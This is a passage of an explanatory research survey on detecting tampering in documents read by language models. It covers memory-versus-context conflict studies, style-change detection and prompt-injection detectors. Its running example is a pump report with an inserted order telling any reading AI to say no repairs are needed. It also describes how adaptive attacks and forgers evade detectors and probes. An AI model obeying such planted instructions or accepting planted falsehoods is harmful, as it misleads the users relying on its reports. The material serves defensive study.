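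The second classifier separates genuine period prose from imitations by language models. Its AUROC was 0.941 on ordinary test passages and 0.964 on imitations by models that were not represented in its training data. But Underwood and colleagues advise readers not to give it much weight, because a language model can easily defeat it after further training. When they trained GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from the period, the model's score for sounding human rose from 11.9 to 88.4 out of 100, and its score for matching the intended date from 65.8 to 98.9. A forger could train a model in the same way. The classifier also detects only patterns typical of language models, so it offers no particular protection against a paragraph that a person added in 1925.

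A model may also carry present-day assumptions into old texts. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had six models estimate how warm a month had been from German records written between 1500 and 2000. All six drifted towards overestimating warmth in later records, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century on a seven-point scale. Removing explicit dates from the text barely changed the drift in the four models they retested. Creanga and Dinu therefore attribute it to a present-day assumption rather than to the models working out the date, though the old spelling would still have revealed the period. The effect is small, with the year accounting for at most about 5% of the variation in the errors. Even so, a model with this bias might not notice a modern assumption that someone has inserted into an old record.

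### When a document conflicts with the model's memory

Anachronisms, wrong drug doses and wrong authors all conflict with what a model learned in training, and the model can check for them by recalling the fact and comparing it with the text. Most research on such conflicts measures whether a model answers questions with the document's version of a fact or the version it learned. The answers are only indirect evidence of detection, since a model can notice an error and repeat it anyway, as agents do with false search results.

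*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested older models on 1,294 questions about topics such as drug doses, sports records and dates, altering the answer in the accompanying document by varying amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Models followed the document less often when the error was large, and when they had given their own answer a high probability before seeing the document.

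One example concerns the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. GPT-4o also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" in place of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but when the document said "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it gave the correct name. It had named a different player when it had no document, so it presumably worked out the correct name from the absurd one. A careful saboteur would therefore choose a small error in a little-known fact.

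Newer research complicates the point about confidence. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models relied on memory more often, as did most models when the country was frequently written about. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that larger open models changed their answers less when they received documents. But the wording of the question could matter more than size or familiarity. In one model, replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" shifted reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Any forger can also make a false claim more effective by elaborating on it, since every model followed the claim more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens did so.

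In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five larger models on 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote something. He put a false sentence before each question, sometimes after the model had already given its own answer. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

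| Model | False sentence, then question | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

How well known a fact was made little difference in the first column, except for Llama. It mattered once the models had already given an answer. GPT-5.5 abandoned its answer for 95% of the obscure subjects and 71% of the popular ones. These figures overstate how often the models abandoned a correct answer, because without any document they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly.

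Some of the false sentences happened to be anachronisms. In one, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE was the father of Rand Paul, an American senator. In another, a man who died in 1954 directed *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008. Llama rejected both. Claude followed 99% of the same set of sentences, so it rejected at most a handful because of their dates.

The last column suggests that at least three of these models can use their memory to contradict a document but normally don't. Accepting the document is a sensible default, since people usually supply one because it contains information the model lacks. Telling a model to rely on its memory instead would protect it against some false statements but also make it reject accurate new information.

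The risk is greatest for facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about changeable or disputed facts than about stable ones, and that a fact's stability predicted their resistance better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but his questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change. If the effect is real, models resist most on the subjects where a newer document is most likely to be right.

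### Events after the training cutoff

A language model can't check claims from memory if they concern events after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Suppose a model's cutoff is in the spring, and in December it receives a genuine maintenance report that cites a safety rule passed in October. The model has no memory of the rule, just as it would have none of a rule invented by a saboteur, so it could mistake the real rule for an anachronism or a fabrication.

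Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured the problem with 975 news passages, in sets of five. Each set contained one invented article written in the style of a news agency, and the other four passages were genuine. All the news was too recent for the models to know about. The researchers gave each model one passage at a time, with the current date, and asked whether it was fabricated:

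| Model | Fabricated passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

Overall, the four models flagged 97.9% of the fabricated passages but also 45.7% of the genuine ones. If one article in 100 were fabricated, only about 2 in 100 flags would be correct. Even for GLM, which flagged passages least often, the figure would be about 4 in 100. The models had the current date, so a mistaken assumption that it was still an earlier year can't explain the false alarms.

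The models did detect some difference between the real and fabricated articles. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, they chose the right one in 94% of sets, compared with 20% expected by chance. They may have been responding to the way a language model writes news, or to how neatly the invented event answered the set's question. As with the experts who judged period prose, comparing passages made the task easier. Outside an experiment, though, nobody can tell the model how many of its passages are false.

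The best answer about an event after a model's training cutoff is often that the model cannot tell, but models differ greatly in how readily they give that answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events after their apparent cutoffs and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the time, while Gemma 3-4B, a much smaller model, declined only 13% of the time. A model that guesses may compare the document with details it made up.

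A model's internal activity may contain usable signs that a fact it recalls is outdated. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity to recognise recalled facts that have since changed. In six open models, the probe clearly separated outdated answers from answers to a control set of anachronism questions, even though the written answers were nearly identical. Such a probe could detect that the model's version of a fact is outdated, but not whether the document's version is true.

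Some claims about recent events can be refuted without knowing about the event. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model judged 800 false claims about eight events after its training cutoff and named its basis for each verdict. It reported having no reliable basis for only 17% of the claims about the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum. For example, it didn't need news of the meeting to reject a claim that the Forum implants microchips in people. The figure was 55% to 63% for the Paris Olympics, the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore and two other subjects. These percentages are rough because they rely on the model's own accounts of its reasoning, but they fit the pattern in *ClashEval*, where wild falsehoods were easier to resist than modest ones.

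This may be why an older study, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), found no drop in accuracy after the cutoff. GPT-4o correctly judged 72.6% of fact-checked claims from before its cutoff and 80.5% of later ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy also rose, from 66.1% to 79.8%. But the two periods had different claims, and the claims that fact-checkers choose to examine tend to be false. A model that labels everything unfamiliar as false would score well on such a collection but badly on genuine reports from last month.

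## Finding where the writing style changes

An inserted paragraph can stand out by its style even when it is true and consistent with the rest of the document. The paragraph praising the pump's manufacturer may contradict nothing in the report and mention nothing later than 2019, but a reader notices it because it sounds like an advertisement and the sentences around it sound like a technician wrote them. Ken Olson could compare the vocabulary of the paragraph on Jesus with long works by Josephus and Eusebius, but someone with a single maintenance report can only compare its parts with one another. People checking for plagiarism have the same problem when they can't find the source, and most of the research on style breaks comes from plagiarism detection.

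### Turning style into numbers

The traditional features, which depend little on the subject, are the rates of function words such as "the", "of" and "but", sentence length, punctuation and grammatical structure. A program computes them for each stretch of text, measures how much neighbouring stretches differ, and marks a break wherever the difference exceeds a threshold. An inserted paragraph should produce two breaks, and the style after the second should match the style before the first.

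A single sentence gives the program very little to measure. Suppose the technician uses "of" for 3% of his words and the advertiser for 4%. In a 20-word sentence, they would use it an average of 0.6 and 0.8 times. Clearly distinguishing that difference from random variation would take roughly 2,700 words from each writer. Programs need less text than this because they combine many features, but short passages are still a problem.

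PAN, a series of workshops on text forensics, has run competitions on finding changes of author since 2016. *Team "better_call_claude"* (Schmidt, Römisch et al., 2025) recounts their history. One of the first tasks closely resembled tamper detection. Each document had a main author, and programs had to find the segments that other people had written. Entrants used traditional features sentence by sentence and did so poorly that the organisers made the task easier. By 2018 a program only had to decide whether a document had more than one author. The runner-up that year used only the grammatical structure of the sentences, which leaves out most of the information about topic. In 2020 an entrant used a pre-trained language model for the first time and clearly beat the older methods, and the organisers again asked programs to find where the author changed. In 2022 one team got a nearly perfect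 result by finding outside information about the texts online, without solving the stylistic problem.

Most recent systems let a language model produce the features. The model converts each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, trained a model on emails, reviews, blogs and social media posts so that texts by the same person get similar embeddings and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. If *eᵢ* is the embedding of sentence *i*, then

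probability of a break after sentence *i* = σ(*W₂* · ReLU(*W₁* · [*eᵢ*, *eᵢ₊₁*, |*eᵢ* − *eᵢ₊₁*|])).

The classifier receives both embeddings and the difference between them. It learns the weights *W₁* and *W₂* from documents with known breaks. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A second version also receives embeddings of several sentences from each side, which helps when the sentences at the boundary are short.

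### The 2025 competition

*Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with twelve teams. For each pair of neighbouring sentences in a document, a program had to decide whether the author changed. The documents combined sentences from Reddit posts by different authors, taken from four forums on world news, politics, history and legal advice.

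The three sets of documents differ in how much the topic helps a program find where the writing style changes. In the easy set, a document covers several topics, so a program can do well by detecting a change of topic, such as from bus drivers to forum rules. Documents in the medium set stay closer to one topic. In the hard set, all the sentences in a document have the same topic and similar styles.

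The scoring program calculates F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*, once for the breaks and once for the boundaries without a break, then averages the two. If a share *u* of the boundaries have no break, a program that never reports a break scores *u*/(1 + *u*). Such a program scored 0.439 on the easy set and 0.453 on the hard set, so about 22% of the boundaries in the easy set and 17% in the hard set were breaks.

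Boriceanu and Băltoiu (2025) chose their features by hand, including patterns of which words follow which, and had the best score on the easy set. Księżniak, Węcel and Sawiński (2025) first trained their models to recognise punctuation such as question marks and quotation marks, and then to find breaks. The strongest systems overall used DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. These are the test scores of some of the systems, along with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no training examples:

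| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the task (team wqd) | 0.958 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| Boriceanu and Băltoiu, hand-chosen features | 0.959 | 0.786 | 0.791 |
| Księżniak and colleagues, punctuation | 0.919 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Schmidt and colleagues, small classifier | 0.929 | 0.815 | 0.731 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no examples | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.661 |
| Never reports a break | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 |

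The classifier that Schmidt and colleagues built has about 127 million parameters, which is very small compared with chatbots. It beat Claude on the easy and hard sets and lost by 0.003 on the medium set. That loss may not be real, because *Better Call Claude* (Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues, 2025) reports the same three scores for Claude as results on the validation set, which contains different documents. On that set the classifier was ahead on all three levels, scoring 0.828 against Claude's 0.818 on the medium documents.

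Römisch and colleagues told Claude to ignore topic and look at features such as modal verbs, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings. They also told it to assume about three authors, because they had found that most of the documents had two to four. Somebody checking a maintenance report couldn't supply that hint. On a sample of 250 documents from each set, GPT-4o scored 0.51 to 0.56 with the same kind of prompt, little better than the 0.49 they got by placing three breaks at random. Claude made more mistakes in documents where it reported more breaks, which suggests it tended to report too many. Much better models are now available, so these scores probably understate what a chatbot could do now.

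### Topic and other giveaways

The best systems scored slightly higher on the hard set than on the medium one, even though the hard set was meant to leave style as the only clue. Sung and colleagues suspect that the systems had learned to spot replies. A new author on Reddit often begins with "Exactly", "Yup" or "Ah", which signals a change of author even when the two people write alike. Claude, which had no training documents to learn these habits from, scored 0.818 on the medium set and 0.661 on the hard one.

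Repeated sentences in the data can also give away the breaks. More than 10% of the sentences are exact duplicates, many from notices that forum moderators post automatically. "In general, be courteous to others" occurs 3,296 times in 15,300 documents. A program that memorises the notice can mark the break where the notice ends without comparing styles. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier relies more on the order and distribution of sentences than on style, and they doubt how well it would generalise.

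Claude used topic to some extent even though its prompt told it not to. It was more likely to report a break between sentences with different meanings. The correlation between similarity in meaning and reported breaks was −0.205 on the easy set and −0.102 on the hard set. A correlation of −0.205 is usually considered weak, although Römisch and colleagues describe it as moderate to strong.

A change of topic can help expose a clumsy insertion, such as the advertisement in the pump report, which changes the subject as well as the style. But a careful forger would write about the pump, leaving no change of topic to detect.

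### The 2026 competition

For 2026 the organisers replaced Reddit with fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about characters from existing books and films. This let them use longer passages that stay on one subject (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). The change also removed the reply words and the moderators' notices.

In October, Sung and colleagues published scores for several systems on the new validation set. Their best system, which combined DeBERTa's embeddings with their own, scored 1.000 on the easy documents, 0.718 on the medium and 0.769 on the hard. A DeBERTa system of the kind that led in 2025 scored 1.000, 0.633 and 0.735. These scores are somewhat inflated, because they also used the validation set to choose the threshold and the best version of each classifier.

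The perfect score covers more than 100,000 boundaries between sentences of about 30 words each. Style alone could hardly separate the authors every time from so little text, so the easy documents must contain a stronger clue, most likely topic.

Sung and colleagues were surprised by the low scores on the other two sets, since there was far more training data than in 2025. On the medium set, a change in the share of boundaries that are breaks could account for the whole drop. *STEB* (2026), a collection of tests for style embeddings, reports that up to about 96% of neighbouring pairs in that set have the same author. A program that catches 78% of breaks and wrongly marks 6% of the other boundaries would score about 0.86 on the 2025 medium set, the same as the combined system. If only 4% of boundaries were breaks, the same program would score 0.72. It would recognise style just as well, but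 only about a third of the breaks it marked would be real.

**Standardised prose.** Genre also affects how well models find style changes. Sung and colleagues built further test documents from five genres, with two to four authors per document. DeBERTa scored 0.913 on posts from science and technology forums but 0.609 on instructions, where everyone uses the same technical terms and step-by-step format. Their own model scored higher on instructions, at 0.694, but instructions were still the hardest genre. Maintenance reports are probably more like instructions than like forum posts.

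### Looking for another model's sentences

People know the style of a document they wrote better than any outside reader could. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues) tested whether language models have a similar advantage. One model wrote a story, another model (or sometimes the same one) rewrote part of it, and the first model then had to identify the rewritten part. The experiment used six leading models and 36,000 stories.

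The models consistently did better than chance, but accuracy varied substantially between pairs of models. Some models' rewriting was far easier to identify than others', and one model could be good at spotting a second model's changes while the second was poor at spotting the first's. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, and with 36,000 stories, accuracy could be clearly above chance but still too low to be useful for checking a document. If each story had ten sentences and one had been rewritten, a random guess would be right 10% of the time, and an overall accuracy of 11% would already be clearly above chance.

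Accuracy fell as the stories got longer. Changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find, possibly because a sentence at the edge of a story has neighbours on only one side to compare it with. Zhu and colleagues asked only which part had changed, so the experiment tests whether models can locate a change, not whether they can tell that there is one. A model that can pick the oddest passage in a story might pick one just as confidently in an unaltered story.

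It's also unclear how much having written the stories helped the models, since they may have noticed awkward transitions between sentences more than an unfamiliar style. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes a related test with edits to a model's reasoning. In one example, a model recognised the tampering because a sentence about the Amazon rainforest interrupted a technical analysis. Any attentive reader could have noticed that without knowing the model's style.

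### Innocent breaks

A moderator's notice in a Reddit document is a real change of author, so a program is right to mark it, but it isn't tampering. Ordinary documents contain many such changes. The pump report might include a safety warning copied from the manual, a paragraph the insurer requires in every report, and notes by a second technician who took over halfway through. Even a single author changes style when moving from a table of measurements to an explanation of what went wrong. Style changes are even weaker evidence of tampering in old texts, because writers often openly reused and extended earlier works. Schmidt and colleagues list interpolation as one of several forms of shared writing once considered normal and even valued.

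False alarms add to the innocent breaks. Suppose a program scores 0.83 on the hard set of 2025, about the same as the winner. If its precision and recall on breaks are equal, it catches about 72% of breaks and wrongly marks about 6% of other boundaries. In a 200-sentence report by one technician, a paragraph inserted in the middle creates two real breaks. The program will probably find at least one of them, but it will also mark about 12 of the other 197 boundaries. It would mark about the same number in an untouched report, so the user can learn almost nothing from the total about whether somebody has altered the text.

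The marked places can still help a person decide where to look. Reading the sentences around a dozen boundaries takes a few minutes, and a second check could compare each suspicious passage with the rest of the report for contradictions or wrong dates. The program would help more if it also looked for the pattern of an insertion, where the first style returns after the second break. The recent PAN tasks don't test this, because a program only has to mark where the author changes, not which passages share an author.

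Some tampering alters only part of a sentence, so it leaves no break between sentences. The PAN tasks assume that each sentence has a single author, as PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) specifies. If someone changes the pressure limit from 6 to 8 bar, the sentence has two authors, but the second wrote only one digit.

### Imitating the surrounding style

A forger can ask a language model to write the false paragraph in the style of the original document. To measure how much this helps, researchers could make two versions of each tampered document, with the same false content written in the model's usual style in one and in the document's style in the other, and compare how often detectors find it. Published experiments have approximated this test in several ways.

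The difference between the easy and hard sets at PAN gives a rough idea of how much similar writing styles lower a detector's score. Claude's score fell by almost 0.2 and the best DeBERTa system's by 0.13. But topic changed along with style, and the writers in the hard set only happened to write alike, whereas a forger would deliberately imitate the original author's style.

In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) studied how Wikipedia's editors use language models. They point out that text a model writes for a narrow task, such as summarising, tends to resemble human writing more closely than an article it writes from scratch. Adding one paragraph to an existing report is also a narrow task, so the new paragraph may be less conspicuous.

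Detectors do very badly when a model revises parts of a human document. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors that had not been trained for the task on essays, reports, news and abstracts that models had revised in stages. After the first round of changes, one group of detectors had an F1 of only 1.5 to 7.6 out of 100 on the AI-written sentences, even though it labelled 80% to 83% of all sentences correctly. After the second round, F1 was between 3 and 19. These detectors look for signs of machine writing rather than a break with the neighbouring sentences, so a style-change system might do better. *LLMTrace* (2025), a collection of texts for locating AI-written passages, reports that performance also drops significantly on text that people have edited manually.

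How good the imitation is depends on how much of the original author's writing the forger has. When Underwood and colleagues had models imitate period prose, further training produced far better imitations than examples in a prompt. An outsider with only the pump report would have to rely on a prompt, but an employee with ten years of reports by the same technicians could train a model on them. That employee would have better material for imitating the style than most checkers have for recognising it.

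Imitating a style may leave a writer's deeper habits intact. *StoryScope* (2026) classified stories by choices such as how openly they state their theme and whether their plot is linear. After Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, overblown description and other typical faults of AI prose, the classifier's F1 score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. But the classifier used whole stories, and a single paragraph about a pump contains few such choices.

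A forger who controls the whole file can insert a paragraph and then have a model rewrite the entire report in one voice. This removes the contrast that a style-change detector depends on. An honest company might also have a model rewrite every report before filing it, so uniform prose is not evidence for or against tampering.

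## Finding instructions inserted into a document

Unlike the rest of the pump report, the added instruction to say that the pump needs no repairs is addressed to any AI reading the report and is meant to control what that AI does. A checker can notice this without another copy of the report, the date of a safety rule or any knowledge of pumps.

An attacker can't easily disguise an inserted instruction, because it works only if the model treats it as a command. A false figure, such as a wrong pressure limit, works best when it looks like the other figures in the document. This difference helps explain why Giri and colleagues' detector caught every inserted instruction but none of the swapped names and numbers in their general-knowledge documents.

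Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds, even when it is labeled as tool output. If a command on a web page sounds like the user, the model represents it internally much as it would a real user request. Attacks were more likely to succeed when this confusion was stronger.

### PromptLocate

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, describe a way to find the inserted text once a detector has flagged a document. Attackers often insert an instruction followed by some data for the model to use. In the pump report, the order might come with an invented inspection result for the AI to quote. PromptLocate looks for the two parts separately:

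1. **Split the document.** The program compares the embeddings of neighbouring words and starts a new segment where they are dissimilar, as well as at the end of each sentence. Splitting only at sentence ends would leave more segments that mix genuine and inserted words.
2. **Find the instructions.** The program joins segments from the start of the document and finds the shortest opening stretch that a detector flags. It marks the last segment of that stretch, removes it and searches again, until the detector passes what remains.
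3. **Find the data.** After each marked instruction, the program tests whether the next few segments fit the text that follows them.

The detector in the second step prompts a language model to repeat a secret random key and ignore the text after it. If the key is missing from the answer, an instruction in that text has probably diverted the model. Jia and colleagues started from DataSentinel, which fine-tunes a model to return the key for clean text and omit it for text with an inserted instruction. They trained the model further on short segments, but it still missed 63% of the contaminated segments when it checked them one at a time. Joining segments gives the detector more context.

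The third step uses a small language model to calculate

inconsistency = log *P*(*r* | *c*) − log *P*(*r* | *c*, *d*),

where *c* is the user's instruction and the clean text so far, *d* is the suspected data, and *r* is the text after it. A positive score means that including *d* makes the rest of the document less likely, so *d* probably doesn't belong. The program chooses the shortest *d* with a positive score, provided the detector passes the remaining text. If there is no such *d*, it marks everything up to the next instruction or the end of the document. This step always removes at least one segment when text follows the instruction, so a lone order in the middle of the pump report would cost the report some genuine words.

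On a benchmark of short texts, typically under 100 words, PromptLocate's precision and recall on the inserted words were between 0.95 and 1.00 for seven kinds of attack. AgentDojo is a harder test, in which an agent works in simulated applications and the inserted instructions arrive in the output of its tools:

| Application | Precision | Recall | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
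|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 | 65% | 0% |
| Travel booking | 0.86 | 0.94 | 54% | 6% |
| Slack messages | 0.97 | 0.73 | 92% | 5% |
| Office workspace | 0.86 | 0.90 | 23% | 6% |

In the Slack tests, the program missed about a quarter of the inserted words, but removing the words it found still stopped most attacks. The missed words would matter more to someone trying to restore the original document.

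Joining segments also helps when an attacker spreads one instruction over several places. Jia and colleagues divided an instruction among three product reviews and mixed them with seven genuine ones. Under one attack, the standard detector, which checked each review alone, missed 69% of the planted reviews and flagged 60% of the genuine ones. PromptLocate missed 2% and flagged 1%.

The PromptLocate paper also introduces eight attacks against its own method. The overlap between the words PromptLocate marked and the words that were inserted was 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the attack these eight were based on, and fell to between 0.86 and 0.96 for the new ones. The two most damaging attacks undermined the third step, for example by putting the data before the instruction. These are good results, but all eight tests assume that a detector has already flagged the document, and PromptLocate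 never runs on documents the detector misses.

### Screening text before the model reads it

A developer can use a small separate model to screen every tool output an agent receives and drop whatever it flags. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these detectors on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran each task's correct tool calls without a language model to get outputs known to be clean, then planted instructions in the data and ran the calls again. A third test, BIPIA, puts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

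The first three columns of figures show recall when each detector's threshold lets it flag 1% of the clean items in that test. The last column shows the share of clean AgentDojo tasks in which the detector raised at least one false alarm at its default threshold:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
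| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |

A developer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a detector that misses nearly everything in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA items. It also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. This didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs carrying new ones. Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the attacks in Liu's audit, but it did include tool outputs with other instructions planted in them. Training on the kind of document being checked seems to matter more than training on the specific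 attack.

Detection also depends on the attacker's aim. Every planted instruction in AgentDojo tries to make the agent do something, such as send money, whereas the instruction in the pump report changes only what the AI tells the user. BIPIA includes a group of instructions that change the answer to the user's own question, and Sheltron caught 87% of them. Liu also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, by giving it the user's request and asking whether the tool output tried to make the assistant do something else. It caught 57.4% of the AgentDojo instructions but only 1% of this BIPIA group. The prompt asked mainly about actions, so a different question might have caught more.

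At the 1% threshold, only about 8% of Horizon-Labs's flags would be correct if one in 1,000 AgentDojo outputs carried an inserted instruction. It may do better at its default threshold, where it flagged none of 339 clean AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of clean τ-bench outputs.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The main model has to process the document anyway, so a probe can check its internal activity for signs of an inserted instruction. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models, the largest being Kimi K3. Each probe used the model's activity just before it replied to estimate whether the latest tool output contained an inserted instruction. The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts not seen in training.

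A probe can get a high score without recognising instructions. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, followed the same training procedure and then predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 from only seven simple numbers, such as how many messages had passed and how long the latest tool output was. In AgentDojo, planted instructions arrive at predictable points and make the output longer. Testing on new applications, as Dong and colleagues did, doesn't expose this shortcut, because the new applications have the same pattern.

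Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run of the same task. With this comparison, the median AUROC across six models fell from 0.99 to 0.87 in applications the probes were trained on. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 80% of the clean moments and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

The probes improved when the researchers added clean moments and harmless notices to the training data and used a slightly different classifier. The probes then flagged 17% of the clean moments and 11% of the notices. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, they caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 79%, though most of that gain came from the new classifier. In applications left out of training, they caught 82%, about the same as before.

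A simple filter that counted words in the latest tool output, trained on the same improved data, distinguished attacks from clean moments at least as well as the probes did. But a threshold set on the training applications transferred badly, catching only 38% of the successful attacks in new applications.

Customers who use a closed model through its provider can't read its internal activity. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on the small open model Qwen3-8B, given transcripts from other models, did about as well as those models' own probes. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that uses the agent's log of tool calls and results instead of internal activity. Log-based detectors can depend too much on their training data. Abbasi and colleagues trained several, including their own version of DriftNet's design, on one benchmark and tested them on AgentDojo, where none ranked the hijacked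 runs better than chance.

### Manuals, recipes and emails

A detector that treats every instruction as an attack would flag many ordinary documents. A pump manual tells technicians to release the pressure before opening the housing, a recipe tells the cook to heat the oven, and many office emails ask someone to do something.

Kale and Vishwanath tested probes on instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The standard probes flagged 90% of these instructions in familiar applications. The improved probes flagged 33%, three times their rate for harmless notices. Their training data included such notices but no requests to people, so adding some requests might lower the rate.

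An instruction meant for the AI can still be legitimate. In an example from *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a writing assistant calls a grammar checker that returns advice such as "use active voice for clarity". *AlignSentinel* sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text without instructions. Its classifier uses the main model's attention, which measures how strongly the model connects each word to the others. On average, words in conflicting instructions had weaker connections to the user's request.

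The better version of AlignSentinel wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless tool outputs and missed 2% to 3% of conflicting instructions, averaged over eight subject areas. On the same material, DataSentinel wrongly flagged between 0% of harmless outputs (in shopping) and 48% (in entertainment). GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, which probably made the test easier. However, AlignSentinel also made almost no errors on the tool outputs of a separate benchmark.

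Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the user's request as well as the document. In an email, "Send the report to Anna" is suspicious if the user asked for a summary, but not if the user asked the agent to act on everything in the email. A detector that reads only the email can't tell these cases apart, but adding the request doesn't always help. When Liu added it to Sheltron's input, false alarms on clean τ-bench outputs rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it for this.

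Many false alarms have nothing to do with instructions. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to the message "Password updated." It also flagged 24.6% of the harmless software documentation in Liu's tests, but only 5.6% after Liu removed formatting such as links and HTML tables.

### Attackers who adapt

Liu's tests used fixed, published attacks, so the recall figures are upper bounds. An attacker who can try different wordings against a detector will do better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies of adaptive attacks. In one, attackers got past each of eight published defences against inserted instructions more than half the time. In the other, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences.

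Dong and colleagues' probes seem to withstand attacks adapted to fool the agent, though they were not tested on attacks selected to fool the probes themselves. After another language model had repeatedly rewritten the attacks, the probes had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.999 on two models. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the attacker had full access to the model and optimised the text against a different probe. Recall fell from 100% to 48% at a 5% false positive rate. The same text hardly affected a separate text classifier, whose recall went from 62.5% to 60%. Using the probe and the classifier together would therefore make attacks harder, although an attacker could optimise against both.

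Developers can train a detector on such attacks. The guard model for web agents in *WARD* (2026) kept near-perfect recall when attackers addressed text to the guard itself, while existing guards missed many more attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark with an adaptive attacker, gives a reason for caution, because the attacker can always run the search again on the retrained detector. In its tests, the most robust defences restricted where the values in a tool call could come from, rather than looking for malicious text. For example, an agent at the plant might accept a new pressure setting only from the user and never from a retrieved report. This wouldn't stop the order in the pump report, because the agent doesn't need a tool to tell the user that the pump needs no repairs.

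Models are also getting better at ignoring inserted instructions. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. But if a model ignores an instruction without mentioning it, the user doesn't know that somebody altered the document.

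An attacker who only wants to change the answer to the user's question may not need an instruction. Jia, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PromptLocate, or any other method, would struggle to find false information planted without one. For example, the attacker could add a sentence in the technician's voice saying that he checked the pump after replacing the seal and found nothing else wrong, instead of ordering the AI to say that the pump needs no repairs. That sentence addresses the same readers as the rest of the report and contradicts nothing in it. Somebody would have to look at the plant's other records to find out that the check never happened.

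## Comparing a document with other sources

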